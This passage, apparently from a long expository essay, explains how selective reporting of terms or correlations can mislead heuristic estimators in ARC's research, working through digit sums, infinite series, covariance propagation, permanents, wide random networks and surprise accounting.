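With twenty digits, selection causes an error of 31.5 in one direction or 19.5 in the other, compared with 12 when no digits are revealed. The gap is much wider for longer sums. If each of n terms is +1 or −1 at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √n away from 0. But about half the terms are positive, so a debater who reveals only those moves the estimate to about n/2.

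| Number of terms | Typical error of the default estimate | Estimate after only the positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

Christiano and colleagues state more generally that if the total of n such unrelated terms has a standard deviation of ε, selection can cause an error of around ε√n. For the ±1 sum, ε is √n, so the error is proportional to n. With infinitely many terms, there may be no limit to how far a debater can push the estimate.

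ARC's 2026 post uses a real sum of this kind. Each whole number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it gets −1. The post considers the average of these values up to 2³⁰, with a default estimate of 0, and warns that the estimator "could have terrible performance" if the values are related in a way nobody has pointed out. The Riemann hypothesis is somewhat reassuring, because it implies that the sum of the first n values grows hardly faster than √n.

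That doesn't help against selection. Among the first 10,000 numbers, 4,953 get +1 and 5,047 get −1, so the total is −94, about what coin flips would give. A debater who works out only the positive values still moves the estimate to 4,953. This takes a lot of work, since each value moves the estimate by only 1, but moving it by 100 takes only 1 percent of the terms.

A neutral party can protect the estimate from a debater only by calculating nearly all the values. Suppose the neutral party has calculated 9,000 of the 10,000 values, chosen at random. About 500 of the remaining 1,000 are positive, so a debater can still push the estimate up by 500, although chance alone would cause an error of only about 32. To limit this push to 100, the neutral party would have to calculate about 9,800 values.

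Taking turns works even less well here than it did with the digits. Each −1 from one side cancels a +1 from the other, so the estimate is 0 at the end of every round until the "high" debater runs out of positive numbers. This happens after 4,953 rounds, when the judge has seen 9,906 of the 10,000 values, so the judge learns something only from the last 94.

### The same facts used as proofs

Christiano and colleagues contrast this with proofs, which bring a reasoner closer to the truth no matter who supplies them. In the twenty-digit example, a reasoner who accepts only what is proved knows at the start that the sum is between 0 and 180. Learning the nine high digits narrows the range to between 60 and 159, while learning only the eleven low ones would narrow it to between 18 and 99. Both ranges contain the true sum, 78. A dishonest debater can choose which part of the range to rule out first,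 but can never rule out the true value.

The midpoints of these two ranges are 109.5 and 58.5, the same as the two misleading estimates. So the proofs mislead only when the reasoner has to name a single number, which requires guessing the unreported digits. For example, a proof verifier given the nine high digits would return no verdict on whether the sum is above 100, while a judge relying on the estimate of 109.5 would say that it probably is.

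But satisfying a cautious verifier takes a lot of work. To prove that the total for the first 10,000 numbers is below 200, someone would have to show that at least 4,901 of them get −1. The default estimate of 0 requires none of this work and is off by only 94.

The 2024 paper lists selected arguments as an open problem. Suppose an argument calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. Christiano and colleagues see two possibilities. The estimator could return the total of the positive terms, which leaves someone else to judge whether the argument was any good. Or it could be responsible for detecting the selection, which would require it to account for how the debater chose the terms, and that isn't part of any of the proofs.

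## Two debaters and an infinite series

With the twenty digits, two debaters who took turns eventually reached the right total because the "high" debater ran out of high digits. In an infinite sum, neither side runs out. An appendix to the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues uses infinite series to show that the estimate may then never settle, even with a debater on each side and proven upper and lower limits on the answer.

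### A finite total and an unlimited estimate

The first series is

X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …

Each f(x) is +1 or −1, with no pattern that anyone has noticed, and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. With s = 2/3, the hundredth term has a size of 0.046 and the thousandth 0.01. As with the digits, each argument gives the value of f(x) for one x, and the estimator can learn f(x) only from these arguments. By default, it guesses that every term is 0.

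If the signs are random, X is finite with probability 1. The variance of X is the sum of the variances of its terms, 1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + …, or about 3.6. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.9, so a judge who has heard no arguments and guesses 0 will typically be wrong by about 2.

But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. The positive terms among the first thousand add up to about 14, and those among the first million to about 149. A debater can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by calculating only positive terms, or as low as they like by calculating only negative ones.

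A debater can mislead the judge even if the judge starts with an accurate estimate. Suppose a neutral party calculates the first million terms, which brings the typical error down to 0.17. The positive terms after the millionth still add up to infinity, and a debater who calculates the next 107,000 positive terms raises the estimate by 10.

Mathematicians call a series like this conditionally convergent, meaning that its total is finite only because the positive and negative terms cancel. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann showed that rearranging the terms of such a series can make it add up to any number, and a debater who picks which terms to calculate next is choosing an arrangement.

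### Why an opponent doesn't repair this

An opponent does help with the ±1 series. Suppose the debaters take turns, each calculating the largest remaining term on their own side. Positive and negative terms are equally common, so after 1,000 turns each, both debaters have reached about x = 2,000 and have left out very little before that point. The estimate is then within about half a unit of X, and most of the remaining error comes from later terms.

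Christiano and colleagues upset this balance by making each f(x) equal 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average value is still 0, so the default estimate is also 0. X is still finite with probability 1, and its standard deviation is about 2.7.

The "high" debater presents the 2s and the "low" debater presents the −1s, both starting with the earliest because those terms are the largest. The effect of their kth turns is as follows:

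- A third of the values are 2s, so the kth of them is near x = 3k. It raises the estimate by 2/(3k)^s.
- Two thirds of the values are −1s, so the kth of them is near x = 3k/2. It lowers the estimate by 1/(3k/2)^s, which equals 2^s/(3k)^s.
- The two turns together change the estimate by (2 − 2^s)/(3k)^s.

Adding up n turns each gives

Ẽ ≈ (2 − 2^s)/3^s × (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/n^s)

The factor in front is positive for every s below 1, and the sum in brackets grows without limit. The estimate therefore goes to infinity, although X is finite and both debaters have played as well as they can.

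For s = 2/3, the factor is (2 − 1.587)/2.080, or about 0.198.

| Turns each | Total of the 2s' terms | Total of the −1s' terms | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | −8.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | −21.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 59.8 | −47.5 | 12.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 286 | −227 | 59 |

Luck in the early terms can shift these figures by two or three units either way. Even so, after 1,000 turns each, the estimate is about two standard deviations above 0, and after a million it is about 22.

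The "high" debater wins because the 2s are worth twice as much as the −1s but are only half as common. This debater has to go twice as far along the series as the opponent to find each 2, but that shrinks the term by a factor of only 1.59, so each of their turns moves the estimate 26 percent more than the opponent's.

After 1,000 turns each, the debaters have calculated nearly every term up to x = 1,500, but only the 2s between 1,500 and 3,000. The judge therefore has a fair sum of the first 1,500 terms plus about 500 terms that all favour one side. With the digits, a one-sided stretch like this disappeared once the "high" debater had nothing left. Here it keeps getting longer, and its length more than makes up for the shrinking terms.

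The "low" debater may know all this but has no better move, since the only arguments available are values of f(x). (A judge who took into account how the debaters chose their terms could correct for it, but this estimator uses only the terms themselves.)

The judge could give the "low" debater two turns for every one of the "high" debater's. Both would then move along the series at the same speed, and the estimate would converge to X. With three turns for every one, the estimate would be about −4.7 after the "high" debater's thousandth turn and would go to minus infinity. The judge has to know how common each side's terms are to set the right ratio. In an ordinary debate probably nobody knows this, and equal speaking time presumably favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones.

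### An answer with proved limits

The trouble so far might seem to arise because X can be any size. Many questions have answers within known limits, as probabilities do. Christiano and colleagues therefore return to the ±1 series with s = 2/3, but count any total above 1 as 1 and any total below −1 as −1, so the answer provably lies between −1 and 1. Their formal definition uses the highest level that the adjusted running totals keep returning to, so the quantity exists even if the series never settles.

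Now a debater calculates negative terms until they add up to −100, which takes about 150,000 terms. The estimator still treats the remaining terms as random, and their sum has a standard deviation of at most 1.9. They would have to add up to 99 to bring the total back to −1, and the chance that their running total ever reaches 99 is below 1 in 2,700. The estimate is therefore almost exactly −1.

The opponent then calculates about 1.2 million positive terms, which brings the total of all terms calculated so far to +100 and the estimate to almost exactly 1. The first debater can reverse this with another 3.9 million negative terms. Each swing takes more terms than the last, but enough always remain for another, whatever the true value is.

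A debater also needs less than 100. Negative terms that add up to −10 would already make the estimator nearly certain, and the first 200 or so negative terms are enough to reach that sum.

The proved limits keep the estimate within 2 of the truth, but it can still fall anywhere between those limits. If the question is whether the total is positive, the estimated probability can swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1, depending on who spoke last. Christiano and colleagues note that adding the imbalance from the previous example makes the debate swing forever while both sides argue.

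### Badly behaved quantities

Christiano and colleagues accept that competing debaters don't remove the problem, but reply that it currently seems to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. Their project depends on this being true.

What they want is an estimator that recognises a good informal argument and then sticks to its conclusion. Suppose such an argument, like the one about twin primes, estimates a quantity X at μ. There should be a formal version π of the argument for which

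Ẽ(X, π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ, whatever the other arguments π₁, …, πₙ are.

The robustness condition is that once the judge has π, the estimate will stay close to μ whichever further arguments a debater adds.

The condition avoids having to define exactly what makes a heuristic argument spurious, which nobody has done. Christiano and colleagues instead choose estimates that experts would be astonished to see overturned, and assume that any argument that overturns one is probably spurious. How far an argument may move an estimate depends on the case. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, and the presumption of independence gives a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance that a random input produces all zeros. Arguments that change this by an amount of about the same size are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery. A designer could cheat by writing the expected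 answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues plan to keep a private set of test cases.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, which they call soundness. It requires only that, for any true statement, further arguments can always bring its probability back above some fixed positive level. An estimator that always follows the longest argument would meet this condition, as would one whose estimates swing back and forth forever, so a judge who has to stop at some point needs the stronger condition.

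None of the series so far can satisfy that condition, because whatever finite set of terms π covers, a debater can calculate more and move the estimate away again. Christiano and colleagues write that if debaters could do this to quantities in general by selecting what to calculate, it would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments."

Some series do satisfy this condition. If the terms are ±1/x² instead, their sizes add up to about 1.64. After the first 100 terms, the rest can't move the estimate by more than 0.01 in total, whatever their signs. Mathematicians call such a series absolutely convergent.

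The small-prime corrections to the twin prime estimate behave in much the same way. The factor for each prime after 5 is slightly below 1, and together these factors lower the estimate by only 6 percent. A debater who selects among them can do little to mislead a judge who has already heard about 2, 3 and 5, though an unknown connection between the primes could still overturn the whole estimate.

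Christiano and colleagues think that some analogue of absolute convergence might guarantee that estimates converge, but they don't know how to define it, and they are disappointed that a proved bound isn't enough. One difficulty is that absolute convergence depends on which series is used to write a number. The natural logarithm of 2 equals 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which a debater can push to any value, but it also equals 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + 1/64 + …, which a debater can move very little. A count of primes or the average output of a circuit has no standard list of terms.

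It is also unclear where bad behaviour begins. A sum of a million ±1s technically satisfies the robustness condition, because someone could calculate every term, but an argument that long is no use to a judge. With shorter arguments, selection can still cause enormous errors in this sum, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that ordinary quantities are safe is therefore a conjecture about arguments of reasonable length, and nobody can test it properly without an estimator.

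### Letting the judge fix the order

The judge could instead have the debaters calculate f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on in order, rather than letting them choose the terms. The estimate is then the running total of the series, which converges to X with probability 1.

For the series of 2s and −1s, the typical error after 2,000 terms in order is 0.7, whereas after 1,000 turns each in the debate, the estimate is 5 or 6 too high. After two million terms, the typical error is 0.2 in order, compared with almost 60 in the debate. When the terms are taken in order, a debater who can choose when to stop doesn't gain much, because the chance that the running total ever moves by more than 3 after the first 2,000 terms is at most about 5 percent.

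The judge can use an order other than 1, 2, 3. If the values are random, any order the judge fixes without knowing them leads to the same total with probability 1, though the sum takes longer to get close to it if the large terms come late. The protection comes from choosing the order before anyone has looked at the values.

Debaters are useful partly because they can point straight to what matters, such as the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. If they may only work through the judge's list in order, they can't bring up a decisive consideration that is in the millionth place or missing from the list.

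Nor can the judge choose an order blindly if everyone can tell in advance which side each consideration favours. Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia (2018), in *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture*, discuss an example from number theory. For how many whole numbers n up to a million is n² + 1 prime? Treating n² + 1 as a random number of its size gives an estimate of 39,313, but the true count is 54,110. The estimate needs a correction for each prime p, depending on how often p divides n² + 1:

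- The prime 2 changes nothing.
- Primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11, never divide n² + 1. They raise the estimate by factors of 3/2, 7/6 and 11/10.
- Primes that leave a remainder of 1, such as 5, 13 and 17, divide n² + 1 about twice as often as they divide a random number. They lower the estimate by factors of 3/4, 11/12 and 15/16.

Using every prime below 100 multiplies the estimate by 1.35 and gives about 53,100, which is close to the true count. A debater who used only the 13 primes that raise the estimate would get 97,000, and one who used only the 11 that lower it would get 21,500. With more primes, the first figure slowly grows without limit and the second slowly shrinks towards zero. Choosing primes for their effect is easy, because it only requires finding each prime's remainder on division by 4.

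Here, the natural order is by size. The correction for p differs from 1 by about 1/p, so the large corrections come first. In this order, the product converges to about 1.3728. Aletheia-Zomlefer and colleagues call the proof delicate and knew of no detailed version in print before their own. The proof doesn't establish that 1.3728 is the right correction, but the evidence for it is good. For n up to a billion, the true count is 1.3727 times the uncorrected estimate.

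An order can look just as natural and still be open to dispute. In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek describe the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. The probability of stopping on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected winnings, added in the order of the tosses, are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69 dollars. Adding the same terms with two wins before each loss, 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, gives about 1.04 dollars. Nover and Hájek point out that rearranging the payoff table can make the game look as good or as bad as one likes without changing the game.

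Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, agree with Nover and Hájek that no order has a special status, not even the order of the tosses, which seems the obvious one to use. They also consider defending 0.69 without relying on an order, on the grounds that a player's average winnings over many games will very probably be close to it. They object that this ignores unlikely results, and that the choice of which ones to ignore is arbitrary. Someone who ignored only the unlikely large losses would have to value the game at infinity.

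Sprenger and Heesen propose instead that there is a limit to how much any amount of money can be worth to a person. Each outcome then contributes at most a fixed amount times its probability, so the series converges absolutely and the order of its terms no longer affects the sum. This works where the limits of −1 and 1 failed because it restricts every contribution, not just the final answer.

Ordinary evidence rarely comes with such a restriction. In a debate about caffeine and learning, the judge could consider the studies in order of date, size or quality, and each debater would argue for the order that put the studies supporting their side first. The judge would have to choose an order before anyone revealed what the studies had found.

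Researchers at ARC have found an order that works for neural networks in one setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The method goes through the network layer by layer, tracking the neurons' average activity, then how pairs of neurons vary together, then relations among three or more. The user chooses only the highest order to track, K, and doesn't pick individual relations. With n neurons in each layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. For networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions have errors 10 to 100 times smaller than random sampling with the same amount of computation.

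In narrow networks, however, including higher orders can make the estimate worse, and the guarantees apply only to random weights. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks and those chosen by an adversary as open problems, and think both will probably require information about the training or selection process. Relations among many neurons can safely be left until last in a random network because they matter little there, but an adversary could presumably build a network in which one such relation matters most.

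## A circuit: choosing which correlations to count

ARC's method for random networks estimates an average by tracking how the neurons vary together. Christiano and colleagues described a general version in 2022, in which an argument about a calculation is a list of correlations to track. Whoever writes the list can mislead a judge by choosing which correlations to include, even if every one of them is correct.

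The calculation is a circuit, a fixed recipe that combines inputs step by step. One small circuit in the 2022 paper takes three random bits and ends by checking whether two intermediate bits differ. If we treat the inputs to every step as independent, each intermediate bit equals 1 with probability 3/8, and the chance that they differ is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47 percent. The true chance is 25 percent, because both intermediate bits depend on the same earlier bit and so agree more often than independent bits would.

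### From means to covariances

The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

Presuming that two quantities are independent means setting their covariance to zero. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, and if two quantities each have variance 1, their covariance equals their correlation.

Christiano and colleagues work mainly with circuits that add and multiply, starting from independent inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, estimates the mean at each step of the circuit. For a sum it adds the two means, which is exactly right. For a product it multiplies them, which is right only if the covariance is zero. For example, in (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are inputs, the two factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because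 z₂ appears in both factors.

Covariance propagation also records the covariance of every pair of steps. It then adds the covariance to the product of the means and gets the correct answer, 1. To continue through the circuit, it needs the covariance of the product XY with each other quantity W, which depends on how all three vary together. It fills this gap by treating the three as jointly Gaussian, which gives

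Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[X] Cov(Y, W) + E[Y] Cov(X, W)

Christiano and colleagues found that, on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, this often gave much more reasonable estimates than using means alone. But they note that it is easy to build circuits where it does worse than a naive guess.

A circuit with a million steps has about 500 billion pairs of steps, so they also describe a sparse version. In this version, an argument is a list of pairs, and the estimator calculates covariances only for those pairs. It treats the covariance of any unlisted pair as zero. If several people submit lists, the estimator merges them.

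### Three variables and eight lists

Suppose X has variance 1, Y is 0.9 times X plus some independent noise, and Z is 0.9 times Y plus more independent noise, with just enough noise to give Y and Z variance 1 as well. Then Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and Cov(X, Z) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (Christiano and colleagues use the first two figures and leave the third unknown.)

The judge wants the variance of X − 2Y + Z, which is small when Y stays close to the average of X and Z. Multiplying out the square gives

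Var(X − 2Y + Z) = 6 − 4 Cov(X, Y) − 4 Cov(Y, Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z)

With all three covariances, this is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 1.62 = 0.42. A debater can name any subset of the three pairs, and the estimator sets the covariances of the remaining pairs to zero.

| Pairs named | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.58 |
| XZ | 7.62 | 7.20 |
| XY, or YZ | 2.4 | 1.98 |
| XZ with one of the others | 4.02 | 3.60 |
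| XY and YZ | −1.2 | −1.62 |
| All three | 0.42 | 0 |

Every covariance behind these estimates is correct. A debater who wants a high figure names only XZ, and the estimate is 18 times too large. The two omitted covariances are bigger than the one named, but the calculation doesn't show this.

### Impossible estimates and merely wrong ones

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and a judge who sees −1.2 knows that something is missing. With XY and YZ named, the full variance is −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z), so the missing Cov(X, Z) must be at least 0.6. The judge can ask for that covariance and get the right answer.

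Covariances limit each other, since if X closely follows Y and Y closely follows Z, then X and Z can't be unrelated. Leaving a covariance off the list can therefore contradict the figures on it. This kind of warning was not available in the sum of twenty digits, because the digits a debater reported put no limits on the others.

But the warning has little to do with the size of the error. Of all the incomplete lists, the one that gives −1.2 comes closest to the truth. The worst estimate, 7.62, is a possible variance. X and Z could have a covariance of 0.81 while Y had zero covariance with both, and the variance would then be 7.62. The named figures are consistent with each other, so no consistency test could reject this list.

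The list with XY and XZ falls in between. Its estimate of 4.02 looks plausible, but the same list gives an impossible variance of −0.42 for X − Y − Z. A judge would miss this by asking only the original question, and would have to test the whole set of covariances for consistency to catch it. But a debater can run the same test beforehand and discard any list that fails.

### Guessing the missing pair

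Christiano and colleagues find the obvious repair, replacing a negative estimate with zero, highly unsatisfying. It discards the information in the named covariances and sets the estimate to the lowest possible value. It also breaks linearity, because the separate terms still add up to −1.2.

A better repair guesses the missing covariance from the named ones. Many joint distributions of X, Y and Z have the named variances and covariances. The estimator picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the fewest assumptions. For three variables with only XZ missing, this gives

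Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81

The variance estimate rises from −1.2 to 0.42, which is exactly right here because Z depends on X only through Y. Since the guess describes a real distribution, the estimated average of any squared polynomial in X, Y and Z is also at least zero.

The repair also lowers the estimate from XY and XZ from 4.02 to 1.10. However, it doesn't change the estimate from the most misleading list, which names only XZ. The maximum-entropy guess for the other two pairs is then zero, so the estimate is still 7.62. Naming only XY still gives 2.4. The repair helps when the named pairs imply something about the missing ones, so a debater can avoid it by naming pairs that don't.

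The repair also removes the negative number that would have warned the judge. Covariances of 0.9 for XY and YZ allow any value from 0.62 to 1 for XZ, so the true variance could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.8. If it were 0.04, the repaired estimate of 0.42 would be about ten times too high.

The gain is larger for longer chains. Christiano and colleagues give five variables, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours. Counting only neighbouring pairs gives y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ a variance of 5 − 4 × 1.8 = −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess for the covariance is 0.81 for variables two places apart, 0.729 for three places and 0.656 for four, and including these raises the estimate to about 1.06. For an alternating sum of a hundred such variables, the estimate is −78 from neighbouring pairs alone and about 5.8 with the maximum-entropy guesses included.

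If the listed pairs form a chain or any other tree, a computer can find the repaired estimate in time proportional to the number of variables. For other lists, it can find the maximum-entropy distribution or calculate every covariance. This takes longer, roughly in proportion to the square of the number of steps in the circuit, but it is feasible for circuits of moderate size.

### Correlations among larger groups

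Checking only pairwise correlations can completely miss a dependence among three variables. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, each scored +1 or −1, and let C be their product. Every pair has covariance zero, yet A × B × C is always 1.

Cumulants measure links like this. The joint cumulant of a group of quantities is the part of their average product that smaller groups don't account for. For one quantity it is the mean, for two it is the covariance, and for A, B and C it is 1. Cumulant propagation extends the sparse method by letting the list include groups of any size and counting every omitted group as zero. Larger groups make a list even more necessary, because a million steps form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three, and tracking all the groups larger than that could take exponential time.

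Impossible estimates also become harder to repair. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable X with mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, which means that X occasionally takes values far from zero. The third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the list leaves out the sixth. (These are cumulants of X with copies of itself.) If the sixth counts as zero, the average of X⁴ is 103 and the average of X⁶ is 1,515, so

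E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085

(Their figure is −8,485 because they use 100 for the average of X⁴.) Any variable with these properties must have a sixth cumulant of at least 9,094, so a guess of zero is far too low.

Maximum entropy doesn't supply a better one. X could follow a Gaussian nearly all the time and very rarely take an enormous value. As these exceptions become rarer and larger, the sixth cumulant can go to infinity while the entropy approaches that of a Gaussian. The entropy never reaches that limit, so no distribution attains the maximum.

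In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but may take too much computation to find. Suppose someone knows everything about every five of six variables, but not the joint cumulant of all six. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate the maximum-entropy guess in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The estimator could avoid guessing for pairs by calculating everything, but doing that for larger groups also takes too much computation.

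Christiano and colleagues ran into a related barrier in 2024. They wanted to estimate the average product of many jointly Gaussian variables so that the errors would be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They suspect that other estimators with the same property are also infeasible to compute.

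### A permanent with every entry known

An estimate can be impossible even if the judge knows every correlation, as the permanent of a matrix shows. Better guesses about the missing correlations may therefore not fix these failures.

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. Its formula is the same as the determinant's, but without the minus signs. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, so a heuristic argument might calculate a few of them and count the rest as zero.

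For example, take three variables with variance 1 and a covariance of −0.5 between each pair. Their covariance matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Its permanent has six terms:

1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 1.5

The permanent of a covariance matrix is never negative, which Christiano and colleagues prove briefly by writing it as a sum of squares. A debater who reports only the last two terms of the permanent's expansion therefore gets an impossible estimate, −0.25. But reporting only the first four gives 1.75, and nothing about that estimate shows that terms are missing.

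The judge already has the whole covariance matrix, but the estimator would also need to know how the reported products limit the unreported ones. Returning zero would assume, without reason, that the unreported terms exactly cancel the reported ones. Each product corresponds to a way of rearranging the columns, and Christiano and colleagues found a better estimate for the special case where the reported rearrangements give the same result in any order. They don't know how to extend it to an arbitrary selection of terms.

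### Estimators that choose their own correlations

A judge could avoid cherry-picked lists by using an estimator that needs no list. ARC has since built some while trying to beat random sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets out the goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Every network should have an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. The estimator has to work from the network's structure instead of generalising from tested inputs. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

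The main use would be to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that uses this structure needs about three million samples to measure the three probabilities, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸.

In the same example, if two of the conditions always occur together and a selective explanation leaves this out, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. The judge would have no warning, because 10⁻¹⁸ is also a valid probability.

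Nobody needs to write an explanation for networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues use a fixed cut-off by order, so a debater has nothing to select. This cut-off works partly because the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is typically small, around 1/√n for a layer of n neurons.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth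 order.

The algorithm does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a network's final value exceeds a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm still had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

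A fixed rule can still omit something important. Relations that include the same neuron more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm has to handle them separately. When Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments for these relations, the error stopped falling with width. This omission affected a whole class of networks, so the designers could find it through analysis and testing.

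Other estimators avoid lists in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers problems such as counting the solutions to a random logic formula and estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. These quantities are averages of a product of many random factors. The estimator includes the factors one at a time and replaces each intermediate result with a simpler approximation. An earlier version for random half-spaces used the closest low-degree polynomial as the approximation. Nobody has to choose which terms of the permanent to calculate, but the method relies on the matrix being random.

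ARC also hoped that such estimators could always do slightly better than sampling. When sampling uses N inputs, its squared error shrinks like 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Under the conjecture, a structural estimator could always keep the corresponding total finite, a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is possible for several problems but not all. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof.

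One of their positive results is a speed-up for covariances after a series of linear steps, and it holds in the worst case, even if an adversary chose the steps. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2022, when they looked for a fast way to estimate variances after two linear steps without tracking every pair. Neural networks also have nonlinear steps, and there is no comparable result for those.

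The problem is far from solved even for random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited outsiders to improve on the algorithms and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and that trained networks are the ultimate goal.

### Who writes the list for a trained network?

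Training can make one relation among many neurons far more important than the simpler relations the algorithm tracks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which of these relations to follow. The estimator would then rely on a list of relations, which again raises the question of who writes the list.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made partial progress on a very wide network with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. The largest cumulants in this network are not necessarily those among the fewest variables, so a cut-off by order could miss the most important ones. The estimator instead receives a summary of the network as advice and calculates the cumulants from it. In November 2025, ARC believed it could build this summary during training, but it had not yet found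 an efficient way to do the rest of the calculation for every width.

ARC wants the advice to come from a second algorithm rather than a debater. The algorithm would monitor training and record structure as it forms, taking no more than about as long as the training itself. The estimator's accuracy guarantee would then cover the two algorithms together, on average over the randomness in training.

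This arrangement doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. Suppose the training process tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The algorithm watching the training can detect this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the advice without proof. If a debater supplied the same advice, the guarantee would no longer apply. ARC has considered a version with checkable advice, but it would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which would probably make it impractical.

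A judge might prefer to have an algorithm search the finished network for correlations, rather than rely on anyone's account of the training. ARC doubts that this can work against an adversary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, neither the algorithm nor an honest debater could find the important correlations.

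Watching the training would get around this only if the algorithm doing the watching could recognise structure and turn it into useful advice. ARC's Michael Winer wrote in June 2026 that they didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand."

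## Scoring an explanation by its length and the surprise it leaves

A judge who can't trust whoever writes the list of considerations could score each list and prefer short ones that explain a lot. Jacob Hilton described such a score in 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The score is how surprising a fact remains after someone has explained it, plus how surprising the explanation itself is.

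The idea came partly from work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small neural network. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but needs the longest proof, while the shortest proof shows only that the network is at least 0 percent accurate. Proofs that use more of the network's structure give a tighter bound for the same length. ARC wanted a similar way to assess defeasible arguments, with an argument's length and the surprise it leaves measured in the same unit.

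### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

That unit is the bit. A fact with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score is:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Each half of the circuit combines the eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOTs on some of the connections, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

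| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
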